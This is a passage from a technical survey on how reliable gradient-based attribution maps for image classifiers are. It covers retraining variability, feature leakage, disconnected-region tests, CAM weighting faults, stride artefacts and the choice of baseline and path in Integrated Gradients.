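A pixel is positive in the first map only if about 95 of the 100 networks gave it a positive attribution. Under a normal distribution, its mean attribution must be more than 1.64 standard deviations above zero, so the map is in effect a reliability map with a cut-off. Nearly all the positive pixels lay on the digit, but much of the digit was missing. The 95th-percentile map covered the digit better but also included far more background. Some of that extra background is a statistical effect, because a pixel whose attribution fluctuates evenly around zero always has a positive 95th percentile.

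So the networks agreed mainly on parts of the object, at least in this artificial task. With real photographs, they may agree on the background too. In another experiment by Bykov and colleagues, which used horse pictures with a watermark in the corner, the watermark stood out even in the 5th-percentile map. None of these results separates edges from the rest of the image.

Attributions can be more repeatable for regions than for single pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) averaged the attributions within each region, ranked the regions in every image, and took each region's median rank over a whole test set. The correlations between these rankings for networks trained on different tasks were stable across random seeds. The results are limited to faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, where a given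 position shows roughly the same body part in every image. A stable ranking over thousands of images also doesn't guarantee a stable map for any one of them.

### Networks with the same answers and different gradients

Two networks can label every image identically and still have unrelated gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved this for two-class classifiers in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. Suppose a classifier labels an image x "yes" where h(x) > 0 and "no" where h(x) < 0, and let g be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function. Then there is a function ĥ that gives the same labels as h everywhere but has the gradient of g outside an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary.

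The construction is simple. If g always lies between −1 and 1, define

ĥ(x) = g(x) + 2 where h answers "yes",

ĥ(x) = g(x) − 2 where h answers "no".

The added constant gives ĥ the right sign without changing its gradient. The gradient of ĥ has to differ from that of g only near the boundary, where ĥ crosses from positive to negative. For example, h(x) = x has a derivative of 1 everywhere. With g(x) = sin(50x), ĥ gives the same answers as h, but its derivative swings between −50 and 50.

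The theorem shows that networks that predict the same labels need not have similar gradient maps. It proves only that two functions with the same labels and different gradients can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. The result doesn't extend to scores, because two networks with the same score at every point around an image would also have the same gradients there.

Black and colleagues trained 200 networks on each of two image datasets, changing only the random seed. They compared the gradient maps of one image in different networks and, as a baseline, the maps of different images in one network. On pictures of clothing, the structural similarity was 0.25 across networks and 0.50 across images, so retraining changed a map more than swapping the picture did. On microscope images of colon tissue, the result was the opposite, with 0.82 across networks and 0.18 across images.

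A separate experiment removed a single training image instead of changing the seed. The similarity between networks was 0.62 for clothing and 0.81 for colon tissue. Because this gap is large, a repeatability figure from one task is a poor guide to repeatability on another.

### Repeated training on medical images

Repeatability matters particularly in medicine, where a heatmap may draw a doctor's attention to part of a scan. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared eight methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They computed the structural similarity between maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and between maps from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121.

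| Dataset | Method | Same architecture | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | XRAI | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Pneumonia | XRAI | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Pneumonia | SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.18 |

XRAI, which scores whole segments, was the most repeatable method on both datasets. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable within one architecture, with a score of 0.18 on collapsed lungs. Arun and colleagues used one pair of networks per comparison, so the spread they report is between images and doesn't show how much the scores would change with another pair.

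Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with networks trained to locate the abnormality directly. Two such networks for collapsed lungs agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98. This is a demanding standard, because both networks learned from outlines drawn by experts, which pushed them towards the same answer, while an ordinary classifier's training doesn't specify which part of the image it should use. The comparison still supports their advice to use a localisation network when the goal is to find the abnormality.

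The highest point of a map may be more dependable than the rest. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, repeatedly trained networks to detect foreign objects in chest X-rays and an unwanted structure in heart scans. They used NormGrad, which combines the sizes of gradients and activations inside the network, and checked whether the map's peak fell on the marked region. The scores were 0.863 and 0.778. This test measures localisation, so two maps can both pass it and still differ everywhere except at the peak.

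Such tests are still not routine. The review *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* found that studies often appealed to explainability but evaluated it inconsistently, and recommended stability tests.

### Stability as a property of a model and a method

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper from July, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that architectures can't be ranked by how stable their explanations are without naming the attribution method. They say a claim of stability should either hold for several methods or state which one it applies to.

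The evidence comes from fine-tuning three networks, pretrained on ImageNet, to sort chest X-rays into five classes. The researchers first trained only the new final part of each network, then unfroze layers of the pretrained network as well. They compared maps from the two stages using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so changes in the maps couldn't come from corrected mistakes.

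Both attribution methods are variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ weights each feature map using higher-order gradients. The scores measure how much the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning overlap, and a score of 1 means the areas are identical.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
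| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable network and DenseNet201 was second. With Grad-CAM++, the two swapped places. ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods. The gap between methods also depended on the disease. For InceptionV3, the overlap fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++ on COVID-19 images, but only from 0.767 to 0.725 on images with lung opacity.

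Elangovan and Ting also report the correlation between the two maps, which again reverses the order of the models. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the highest overlap but the lowest correlation, at 0.220, while ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap and the highest correlation, at 0.403. One possible reason is that overlap favours broad maps. Two unrelated areas that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67. How stable the maps appear therefore depends on the measure as well as on the model and the method.

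The experiment supports the narrow claim that one method isn't enough to establish general stability. It is weaker evidence about which architecture to choose. It compares two stages of training rather than independent repeats, and the networks improved between those stages, so some change in the maps was to be expected. Another random seed might also change the ranking of the networks.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 methods on six measures, including stability under small image changes. It did not measure stability under retraining, but its rankings also differed by dataset and training task. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 for ImageNet but 7.78 for CT scans. Rankings also differed between two vision transformers of the same design trained on different tasks.

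### Error or a correct account of different networks

Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the map is supposed to explain. Woerl and colleagues consider a researcher who trains a classifier on tissue images to learn which features predict the course of a disease. The classifier is only a tool, and the random seed has nothing to do with the disease, so for this researcher anything in the map that changes with the seed is noise, and a single map is inadequate evidence.

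Someone who wants to know why one particular network made a decision needs something else. Suppose every training photograph of a dog shows the ears and the snout equally clearly, and let x₁ and x₂ measure how visible they are. The score

S = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

is then the same for every value of a, so training has no reason to prefer one feature. If half the runs end with a = 1 and half with a = 0, half the gradient maps mark only the ears and the others only the snout. Each map is exactly right about its own network. Yet both features have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the SNR is 1. The averaged map correctly shows that both features predict "dog", but it describes none of the individual networks.

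The variation between maps probably comes from both real differences between the networks and noise. After viewing many maps in succession, Woerl and colleagues thought that the networks partly relied on different features of the class, and that the maps also contained varying amounts of background noise. Black and colleagues likewise suggest that training can produce networks with different rationales that work equally well. Neither observation shows how much of the variation comes from each source.

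A deletion test could help distinguish differences in the features that networks use from noise in their maps. For each network, one would delete the pixels that its own map ranks highest and then, from a fresh copy of the image, the pixels that another network's map ranks highest. If the networks use different features, each network's score should fall faster with its own map. If the maps differ only through noise, the choice of map should make little difference.

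When an auditor is checking a network already in use, averaging maps over 30 other networks could hide the fault the auditor is looking for, such as reliance on a watermark that only this network learned. Retrained networks are still useful for comparison, because they show how much maps ordinarily differ between training runs.

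## Regions highlighted although the network does not use them

A map can remain stable under noise and retraining and still highlight a region that the network ignores. To detect this error, several groups have built images or networks in which they know beforehand that one region doesn't matter.

### A digit and a block without information

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made such images from handwritten digits. Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, placed one above the other in random order. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which is the image's label. The other, the null block, contains a square with lines through it, regardless of the label.

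Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and a simple fully connected network on these pictures, and both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were classifying by the digit alone. Yet their gradient maps highlighted both blocks. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

Shah and colleagues propose "feature leakage" as the explanation, meaning that the gradient highlights places where useful features appear in other images of the dataset, as well as where they appear in this image. To test this, they trained networks on BlockMNIST-Top, a version in which the digit is always in the upper block. Those networks' gradient maps highlighted only the digit. The null block contains the same square in both versions, so whether it is highlighted depends on whether a digit ever appears in its position.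 Leftover effects of the random starting weights are an unlikely cause, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

An image of two pixels shows how leakage can arise. Suppose one pixel is +1 or −1, which is the label, and the other is 0. The function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

gives the right answer for all four possible images. Its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so in the image (1, 0) the empty pixel gets as much attribution as the one with the signal.

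The map is correct as a derivative, because putting a +1 or −1 into the empty pixel would change the score. Shah and colleagues concede that this counterfactual reading seems natural in hindsight. But they object that people usually consult a map to find out which parts of the actual image mattered, and a highlighted null block would mislead them.

In example maps from the same networks, IG, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, also highlighted both the null block and the digit. On the ResNet18, LRP sometimes highlighted only the null block. IG with a black baseline would correctly give the empty pixel in the two-pixel example zero attribution, because that pixel equals the baseline. The lines in BlockMNIST's null block are not black, so IG can still highlight them.

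### What the theorem proves

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. Each input is a row of d blocks, all containing a little noise. One block, chosen at random from the first half, also contains the signal, which is a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the label. The blocks in the second half contain only noise.

The theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. Earlier work showed that if training converges in this setting, it converges to a max-margin classifier, one that makes the smallest margin over all examples as large as possible. Shah and colleagues proved that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every input, has the same non-zero size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. With ten blocks, the gradient is spread evenly over the first five,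 although only one of them contains the signal. The zero gradient on the second half matches the result for BlockMNIST-Top.

The proof shows that some max-margin classifier leaks, but not that all of them do. Shah and colleagues partly filled this gap with an experiment, in which they trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on noise-free inputs of ten numbers each. The network classified every test example correctly, and its gradient put equal weight on all five positions where the signal could appear.

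### Why adversarial training changes the result

For adversarially trained networks, however, gradient maps on BlockMNIST highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The other attribution methods also stopped highlighting the null block.

The reason is easiest to see with five pixels, one of which is +1 or −1 while the rest are 0. Compare the plain sum of the pixels, f, with a function that ignores small values:

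g(x) = 2 × Σᵢ h(xᵢ), where h(t) = max(0, t − 0.5) − max(0, −t − 0.5).

The plain sum and g give the same scores on all clean images. But h is flat between −0.5 and 0.5, so g has zero gradient at the empty pixels. If an attacker lowers every pixel by 0.35 in an image whose signal is +1, the plain sum falls from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong label. For g, the signal pixel still contributes 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.30 and the others contribute nothing, so the label remains correct. Adversarial training therefore favors g over the plain sum, while ordinary training does not. Shah and colleagues used the same attack strength, 0.35, on their ten-number task, and the resulting network's gradient picked out the one position with the signal.

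Adversarial training produces clean maps by changing the network, as it does the stability gains described earlier. A clean map from an adversarially trained network therefore does not show what a normally trained one uses.

### DiffROAR on ordinary images

Photographs have no null block, so Shah and colleagues needed an indirect test for them. Their measure, DiffROAR, compares the pixels with the largest gradients to those with the smallest. One copy of the dataset keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and another copy keeps only the bottom k%. A new network then trains on each copy, and

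DiffROAR(k) = test accuracy with the top k% − test accuracy with the bottom k%.

In ordinary deletion tests, the network is unfamiliar with masked images. Retraining the network on such images removes this weakness. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent across architectures and datasets. A random ranking of the pixels has an expected DiffROAR of zero, and a negative value means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

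The results for normally trained networks differed widely between the four datasets:

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR of the gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive for every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | No better than a random ranking for most k |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% |

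Adversarially trained networks had positive values on all four. But the negative results do not hold for every architecture. With 20% of the pixels kept, DiffROAR was about −5% for a DenseNet121 but 2% for an InceptionV3 and 1% for a VGG11, compared with roughly 15% after adversarial training. For most normal networks, gradient size was therefore a poor guide to which pixels were informative, but it was worse than chance for only some of them.

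DiffROAR also differs slightly from a measure of fidelity, because it shows which pixels a new network can learn from. Shah and colleagues have to assume that the new network learns the same features as the original, but the evidence on retraining in the previous section makes this doubtful for single pixels. A negative DiffROAR value must have a systematic cause, since pure noise in the maps would bring it to zero, but DiffROAR does not identify that cause. Only BlockMNIST shows directly that leakage can cause negative values.

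### Cutting the connection to part of the image

A network trained on BlockMNIST could respond to the null block, even though the block does not help it classify the image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) removed that possibility in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. Their study, published in a journal in 2024, extends *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) from two small networks to seven.

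The DiFull test arranges four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that computes the class scores. The score for the upper left photograph therefore cannot depend on any pixel in the other three. The lower right photograph shows the same class as the upper left one, so the test can detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class, even when it does not affect the score.

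Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method and scored each by

L = positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid.

A perfect map scores 1. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25, which is the chance level.

Two related tests cut fewer connections than DiFull. In the older Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), the whole grid passes through an unmodified network and the four photographs show different classes. A low score is ambiguous because the network may really use the other cells. In one example, two dogs of different breeds share simple features, and the second dog influences the class score for the first. DiPart gives each cell its own head but lets the convolutional layers take input from neighbouring cells, and its results were very similar to those of DiFull.

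The results depended on the method and on the layer at which it was applied. For VGG19 and ResNet152 they were broadly as follows.

| Method | GridPG, input pixels | GridPG, final layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Near chance | Noisy, only slightly better | Nearly perfect at all layers |
| IG, gradient times input | Near chance | About as good as Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect at all layers |
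| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Very poor at the input; marks both same-class cells at the final layer |
| Occlusion | Good for about half the grids | Better | Nearly perfect, slightly lower at later layers |
| RISE (random masks) | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

On GridPG, IG performed about as well as Grad-CAM when both were applied at the final layer. Grad-CAM's usual advantage in locating objects therefore comes largely from being applied at that layer, where it has to explain only the last part of the network.

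Gradients get nearly perfect DiFull scores because of how the test is designed. If the score S is computed from the upper left photograph alone, it does not depend on pixels in the other cells, so its derivative with respect to them is exactly zero in any network and for any image. IG and SmoothGrad average these zeros, so they cannot put attribution there either. The small deviations at later layers come from stretching coarse maps to the size of the grid. Blurring a finished map would also spread some attribution into neighboring cells.

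The DiFull score therefore does not measure noise within the correct cell. A map that filled the upper left cell with random positive numbers and left the rest blank would score 1. Rao and colleagues call a good score necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

Some methods that score well can fail when the network is rewritten without changing its output. LRP, in its best configuration, did well on every test. Rao and colleagues then inserted a layer with two extra units that both collect the activity of the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancel, so the network's output is the same for every image. But this form of LRP follows only positive contributions back through the network, so it passed nearly all the attribution through the positive unit to the disconnected cells, which have no influence on the output. Gradients do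 not have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

### One coefficient for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM, a class activation map (CAM) method, failed DiFull because it gives each feature map a single weight. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) examined this fault in detail in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*.

Take a single feature map with two positions, an upper one with activation 3 and a lower one with activation 2, and suppose the later layers read only the upper one:

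S = 1 × 3 + 0 × 2.

Suppose a feature map has the values (3, 2) at its upper and lower positions, and the gradient of the score with respect to them is (1, 0). Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the average gradient, 0.5, and gets (1.5, 1.0), so it highlights the lower position although the score doesn't depend on it. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gets (3, 0).

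Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified a VGG16 to test whether this happens in a trained network. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and the researchers permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the next layer. Each remaining row still depends on a fairly large area of the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24%) cannot affect the output. The modified network classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change.

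They tested it on two sets of 100 pictures with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip. STACK-MIX joins two ImageNet photographs, and STACK-GEN uses pictures from the image generator DALL·E 3. The score μ is the length of the map's hidden part, treated as a vector, divided by the length of the whole map:

μ = ‖map in the hidden strip‖ / ‖whole map‖.

μ is a ratio of lengths, not the share of attribution in the strip. A map with the same value everywhere would have μ = √0.24, or about 0.49. The table gives the average μ multiplied by 100.

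| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM assigned less attribution to the hidden strip than a uniform map would, but still far more than zero. EigenCAM assigned slightly more than a uniform map. ScoreCAM and AblationCAM also failed, even though they find their weights without gradients, by masking the image or removing feature maps. This supports the diagnosis that the problem comes from weighting each feature map by a single coefficient rather than from the gradient.

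HiResCAM gets a perfect score but makes the opposite error. Its map is blank over the nine disconnected rows, which cover 61% of the image after stretching, but only 24% of the image has no influence on the network's output. The other blank pixels can affect the output through the rows above them. HiResCAM cannot show this influence, much as IG with a black baseline cannot assign importance to black pixels.

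Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a small network with random weights whose output ignores the lower half of its feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the ignored half. With random weights, the weighted sum of feature maps at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment because this argument does not automatically apply to trained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name the restriction to untrained weights as the main limitation of their analysis.

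How much this error matters depends on the architecture. In a standard ResNet, the last feature maps go straight into an average over all positions, so every position in a given map has the same gradient, as Rao and colleagues note. Averaging the gradients therefore changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at that layer. The error can arise when later layers treat positions differently, as VGG's fully connected layers do, or when Grad-CAM is applied to an earlier layer.

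### Unused and disconnected regions

The gradient map fails on BlockMNIST but passes DiFull because a gradient detects possible influence. The null block in BlockMNIST contains no digit, but the network could respond to one there, so the gradient can highlight the block. In DiFull, the other cells are disconnected from the output being explained, so changing them has no effect and their gradient is zero.

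As in BlockMNIST, objects in real photographs usually appear in different places from one image to the next, and nearly every pixel is connected to the output of an ordinary classifier. Leakage is therefore the more relevant concern for someone reading a gradient map, though its size in photographs is unknown. The two experiments with cut connections prove that Grad-CAM can highlight pixels that have no influence on the output, but both use networks altered for the purpose, so they don't show how often this happens in unaltered networks.

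None of these experiments tests whether a map would reveal a misleading cue that a network does use. Testing this requires training a network to rely on a planted cue.

### Grid patterns from strides and pooling

Some of the fine texture in gradient maps comes from how networks shrink their feature maps. A convolution with stride 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, so different pixels are multiplied by different filter weights. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example with a uniform image of 16 by 16 ones and a 2 by 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels in every group of four and −1 at the fourth, so the gradient map shows a regular grid even though the image has no features.

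In the extreme case, a single-pixel filter with stride 2 skips three quarters of its input positions, which then receive no gradient through that layer. According to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023), both ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain such layers. The networks' other connections still pass gradient to the skipped positions. Max-pooling has a similar effect, because it sends the whole gradient of each window to the largest value.

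Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured these patterns by splitting gradients into coarse and fine components. In a ResNet50, the fine components rose sharply at each max-pooling step, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the effect. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so training is not the cause.

Muzellec and colleagues then removed the finest components before computing the maps. Faithfulness, here the insertion score minus the deletion score, rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the gradient map and from 0.24 to 0.31 for IG. They had tuned the cut-off to maximise this score, though on other images. A second fidelity measure, which correlates attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.39 for the gradient map. They attribute this to a bias in that measure towards fine detail. But insertion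 tends to favour spread-out maps, so it may have the opposite bias, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Whether the grid is an error is also debatable. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first of the strided convolutions in several networks with smoother layers trained to imitate them. A ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the maps computed at hidden layers became less noisy. With DeepLIFT, the average insertion score improved by about 2%, but the deletion score got about 12% worse. The researchers suggest that the original network may really depend on some pixels more than on their neighbours.

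If so, the grid correctly describes the network but not the object. If the photograph were moved one pixel to the side, the grid would stay in place and its strong values would fall on different parts of the object. Someone who wants to know which features matter can reasonably smooth the grid away.

### Image borders

Evidence about borders is less direct. Most convolutional networks pad each feature map with zeros so that the filter can be centred on the outermost positions. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, point out that with one row of padding, a 3 by 3 filter covers a corner pixel at four positions and a pixel well inside the image at nine. The difference grows exponentially over many layers, so pixels near the border have far fewer routes to the output.

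The padding can also be uneven. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a ResNet's strided layers use the padded zeros only at the top and left. Retraining on 225 by 225 images made the learned filters more symmetric and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. In a traffic-light detector, padding created a band near the top of the image where a clearly visible light received a detection score of only 7%.

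These findings suggest that gradient maps could be systematically fainter near the border. However, Alsallakh and colleagues counted routes with every weight set to 1 and did not measure attribution maps. Trained weights could offset or amplify the imbalance.

*Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) compares the saliency maps of U-nets, networks that label every pixel, before and after an object moves from the centre towards the edge while remaining fully in view. The maps changed, and the paper lists zero padding and max-pooling as suspected causes, but the comparison does not separate their effects from those of other possible causes.

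Results on BlockMNIST-Top also suggest that networks treat positions differently. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit from the top block to the lower one, the accuracy of networks that had been perfect fell to about 55%, close to guessing. They attribute this to the digit's closeness to the border, which a convolutional network can use to locate a feature. A map that is faint near an edge may therefore accurately reflect a network that responds less there. Only a test such as moving the object can distinguish this from a fault in the map.

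## How the baseline and the path decide which pixels get credit

Because IG multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero attribution, however much the network relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a killer whale that the ImageNet classifier Inception V4 recognised correctly. With a black baseline, the map didn't highlight the black parts of the whale.

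The effect is easy to reproduce with one pixel x, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a score that is higher for darker pixels:

f(x) = −3x.

The derivative is −3 everywhere. For a black pixel, x = 0, IG gives

from a black baseline: (0 − 0) × (−3) = 0,

from a white baseline: (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3.

Both values are correct. The black pixel raises the score by 3 compared with a white pixel, and changes nothing compared with another black pixel. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) conclude that any image can serve as the baseline, as long as people read the map as explaining the difference between two images. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended a baseline with a near-zero score and no visible signal. Cui and Fan drop the near-zero requirement because object detectors return boxes and class scores even for an all-black picture.

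This reading is consistent, but someone who asks why a network labeled an image "killer whale" usually has no second image in mind to compare it with, so they end up using the software's default.

### Alternatives to a black baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative baselines. One sets every pixel to the allowed value farthest from its real one, so no pixel equals its baseline, but the resulting image still contains a lot of information about the photograph. A blurred copy represents missing detail more naturally, but it gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. With random noise, a few pixels match the baseline by chance and get no credit.

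Averaging the maps from many baselines removes those chance gaps. The version called expected gradients uses training images as the baselines, and it needs more samples than IG before the attributions add up correctly. For a linear score, however, averaging only moves the blind spot. If w is a pixel's weight, the average attribution is

w × (x − average baseline value).

Averaging attributions over a black and a white baseline gives a mid-grey pixel zero credit if the gradients along the two paths are the same, because the pixel differs from the two baselines by equal and opposite amounts. In a real network the gradients differ between the paths, so the two attributions usually do not cancel exactly.

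No baseline is best for every kind of image. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how well IG maps separated the pixels that people had marked from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For an Inception network on ImageNet, the score was 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 with an average over two random ones. For retina photographs, the black baseline scored higher, at 0.833 compared with 0.791 for random.

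In May, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported a larger effect in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They used a ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet pictures, and scored each map by subtracting its deletion score from its insertion score. Their method, spectral IG, adds the image's strongest patterns before the fine detail, while guided IG moves pixels with small gradients first.

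| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Changing IG's baseline from black to a blurred copy of the image nearly doubled its score. Spectral IG's score varied far less, and its lead over IG in the table fell from 0.189 with a black baseline to 0.010 with a blurred one. Kim and colleagues used a black baseline for IG in their main experiments, so much of the advantage they report there for Spectral IG may come from a poor baseline for IG.

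### Adding a constant to every image

The meaning of a "zero" baseline depends on how the software codes the pixels. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two digit classifiers that differ only in this coding. The first takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values run from −1 to 0.

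A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. If every image shifts by m, changing the bias to b − w·m cancels the shift:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

The two networks therefore give the same output and the same gradient map for every digit. But IG with an all-zero baseline produced different maps for the two networks, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. The maps matched when the baseline was the darkest value in the data.

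Kindermans and colleagues then added a picture of a checkered box to every image and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it. Every IG baseline they tried now failed, and the checkered pattern appeared in the map although it had no effect on the output. SmoothGrad didn't help, because it averages maps that all contain the same error.

Shifting the baseline along with the image fixes this, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. The experiment therefore mainly shows the risk of choosing a baseline carelessly. This mistake is easy to make because many networks take pixels with an average value already subtracted, so an array of zeros represents a grey image.

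### Flat, rising and saturated stretches of the path

Even with a fixed baseline, the credit depends on the order in which the pixels change. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) illustrates this with the larger of two pixel values, max(x₁, x₂). Take the image (1, 0.8) and a black baseline. On the straight line between them, the first pixel is always larger, so the attributions are (1, 0). If the second pixel rises to 0.8 first, it gets 0.8 and the first pixel gets the remaining 0.2. Both paths satisfy completeness because the attributions sum to 1, the total change in the maximum.

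On the straight path from a dark or grey picture to a photograph, the score may stay flat while the picture is too faint to recognise, then rise steeply and level off well before the path ends. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a forerunner of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, contains early evidence of this in an Inception network. Over the last 40% of the path, the activations in the deepest Inception layer pointed in almost the same direction as those for the photograph itself.

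Most of an IG map can come from the saturated part of the path, even though IG is supposed to capture the steep part. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) split the path at the first point where the score had made 90% of its total change, integrated the gradients before and after this point separately, and averaged the results over 2,500 ImageNet pictures. The table compares the early and late attributions by each map's length as a vector and by cosine similarity.

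| Network | Position of the cut | Late length / early length | Similarity of full map to early part | Similarity of full map to late part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The late attributions add up to only 10% of the change in score, but they are larger than the early ones and affect the map more. This is possible because large positive and negative attributions can cancel when summed. For example, if two pixels each brighten by 1 while the gradient is (5, −5), they get attributions of 5 and −5, and the score doesn't change.

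The saturated stretch also contributes a lot because it is long, making up 72% of the path for Inception-v3. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in VGG-19 the stretches before and after the cut are almost equally long, and the attributions from after the cut are still 1.73 times as large as those from before it.

To compare fidelity, Miglani and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels first and, in a separate run, the lowest-ranked ones first, then measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area means a better ranking, and zero means the ranking makes no difference. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the early part alone, 0.249 for the full map and 0.157 for the late part. The early part was also the most stable under added noise. The late part isn't pure noise, because its area is still above zero.

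These results are for raw class scores. When the map explains the class probability p instead, the gradient of the class's own score is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This can reduce the contribution from the saturated part of the path, but only if the network ends up nearly certain. When Kim and colleagues switched spectral IG from probabilities to raw scores, the insertion-minus-deletion result fell in all nine combinations of network and dataset, by 0.13 on average. However, that test tracks the network's confidence, so it may favour maps of the probability.

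Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the score and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting an IG map. If the score levels off early while the gradients stay large, they suggest comparing the full map with one computed only from the part of the path before the score levels off.

### Guided IG

IG maps are still speckled after 200 steps, even though averaging many gradients should reduce noise. Kapishnikov and colleagues trace this to the straight path. The gradient along it is about ten times as large as its component in the path's direction, and only that component changes the score along the path. Every image on the path is close to others with very high or very low scores, so the score changes steeply in directions that the path doesn't follow.

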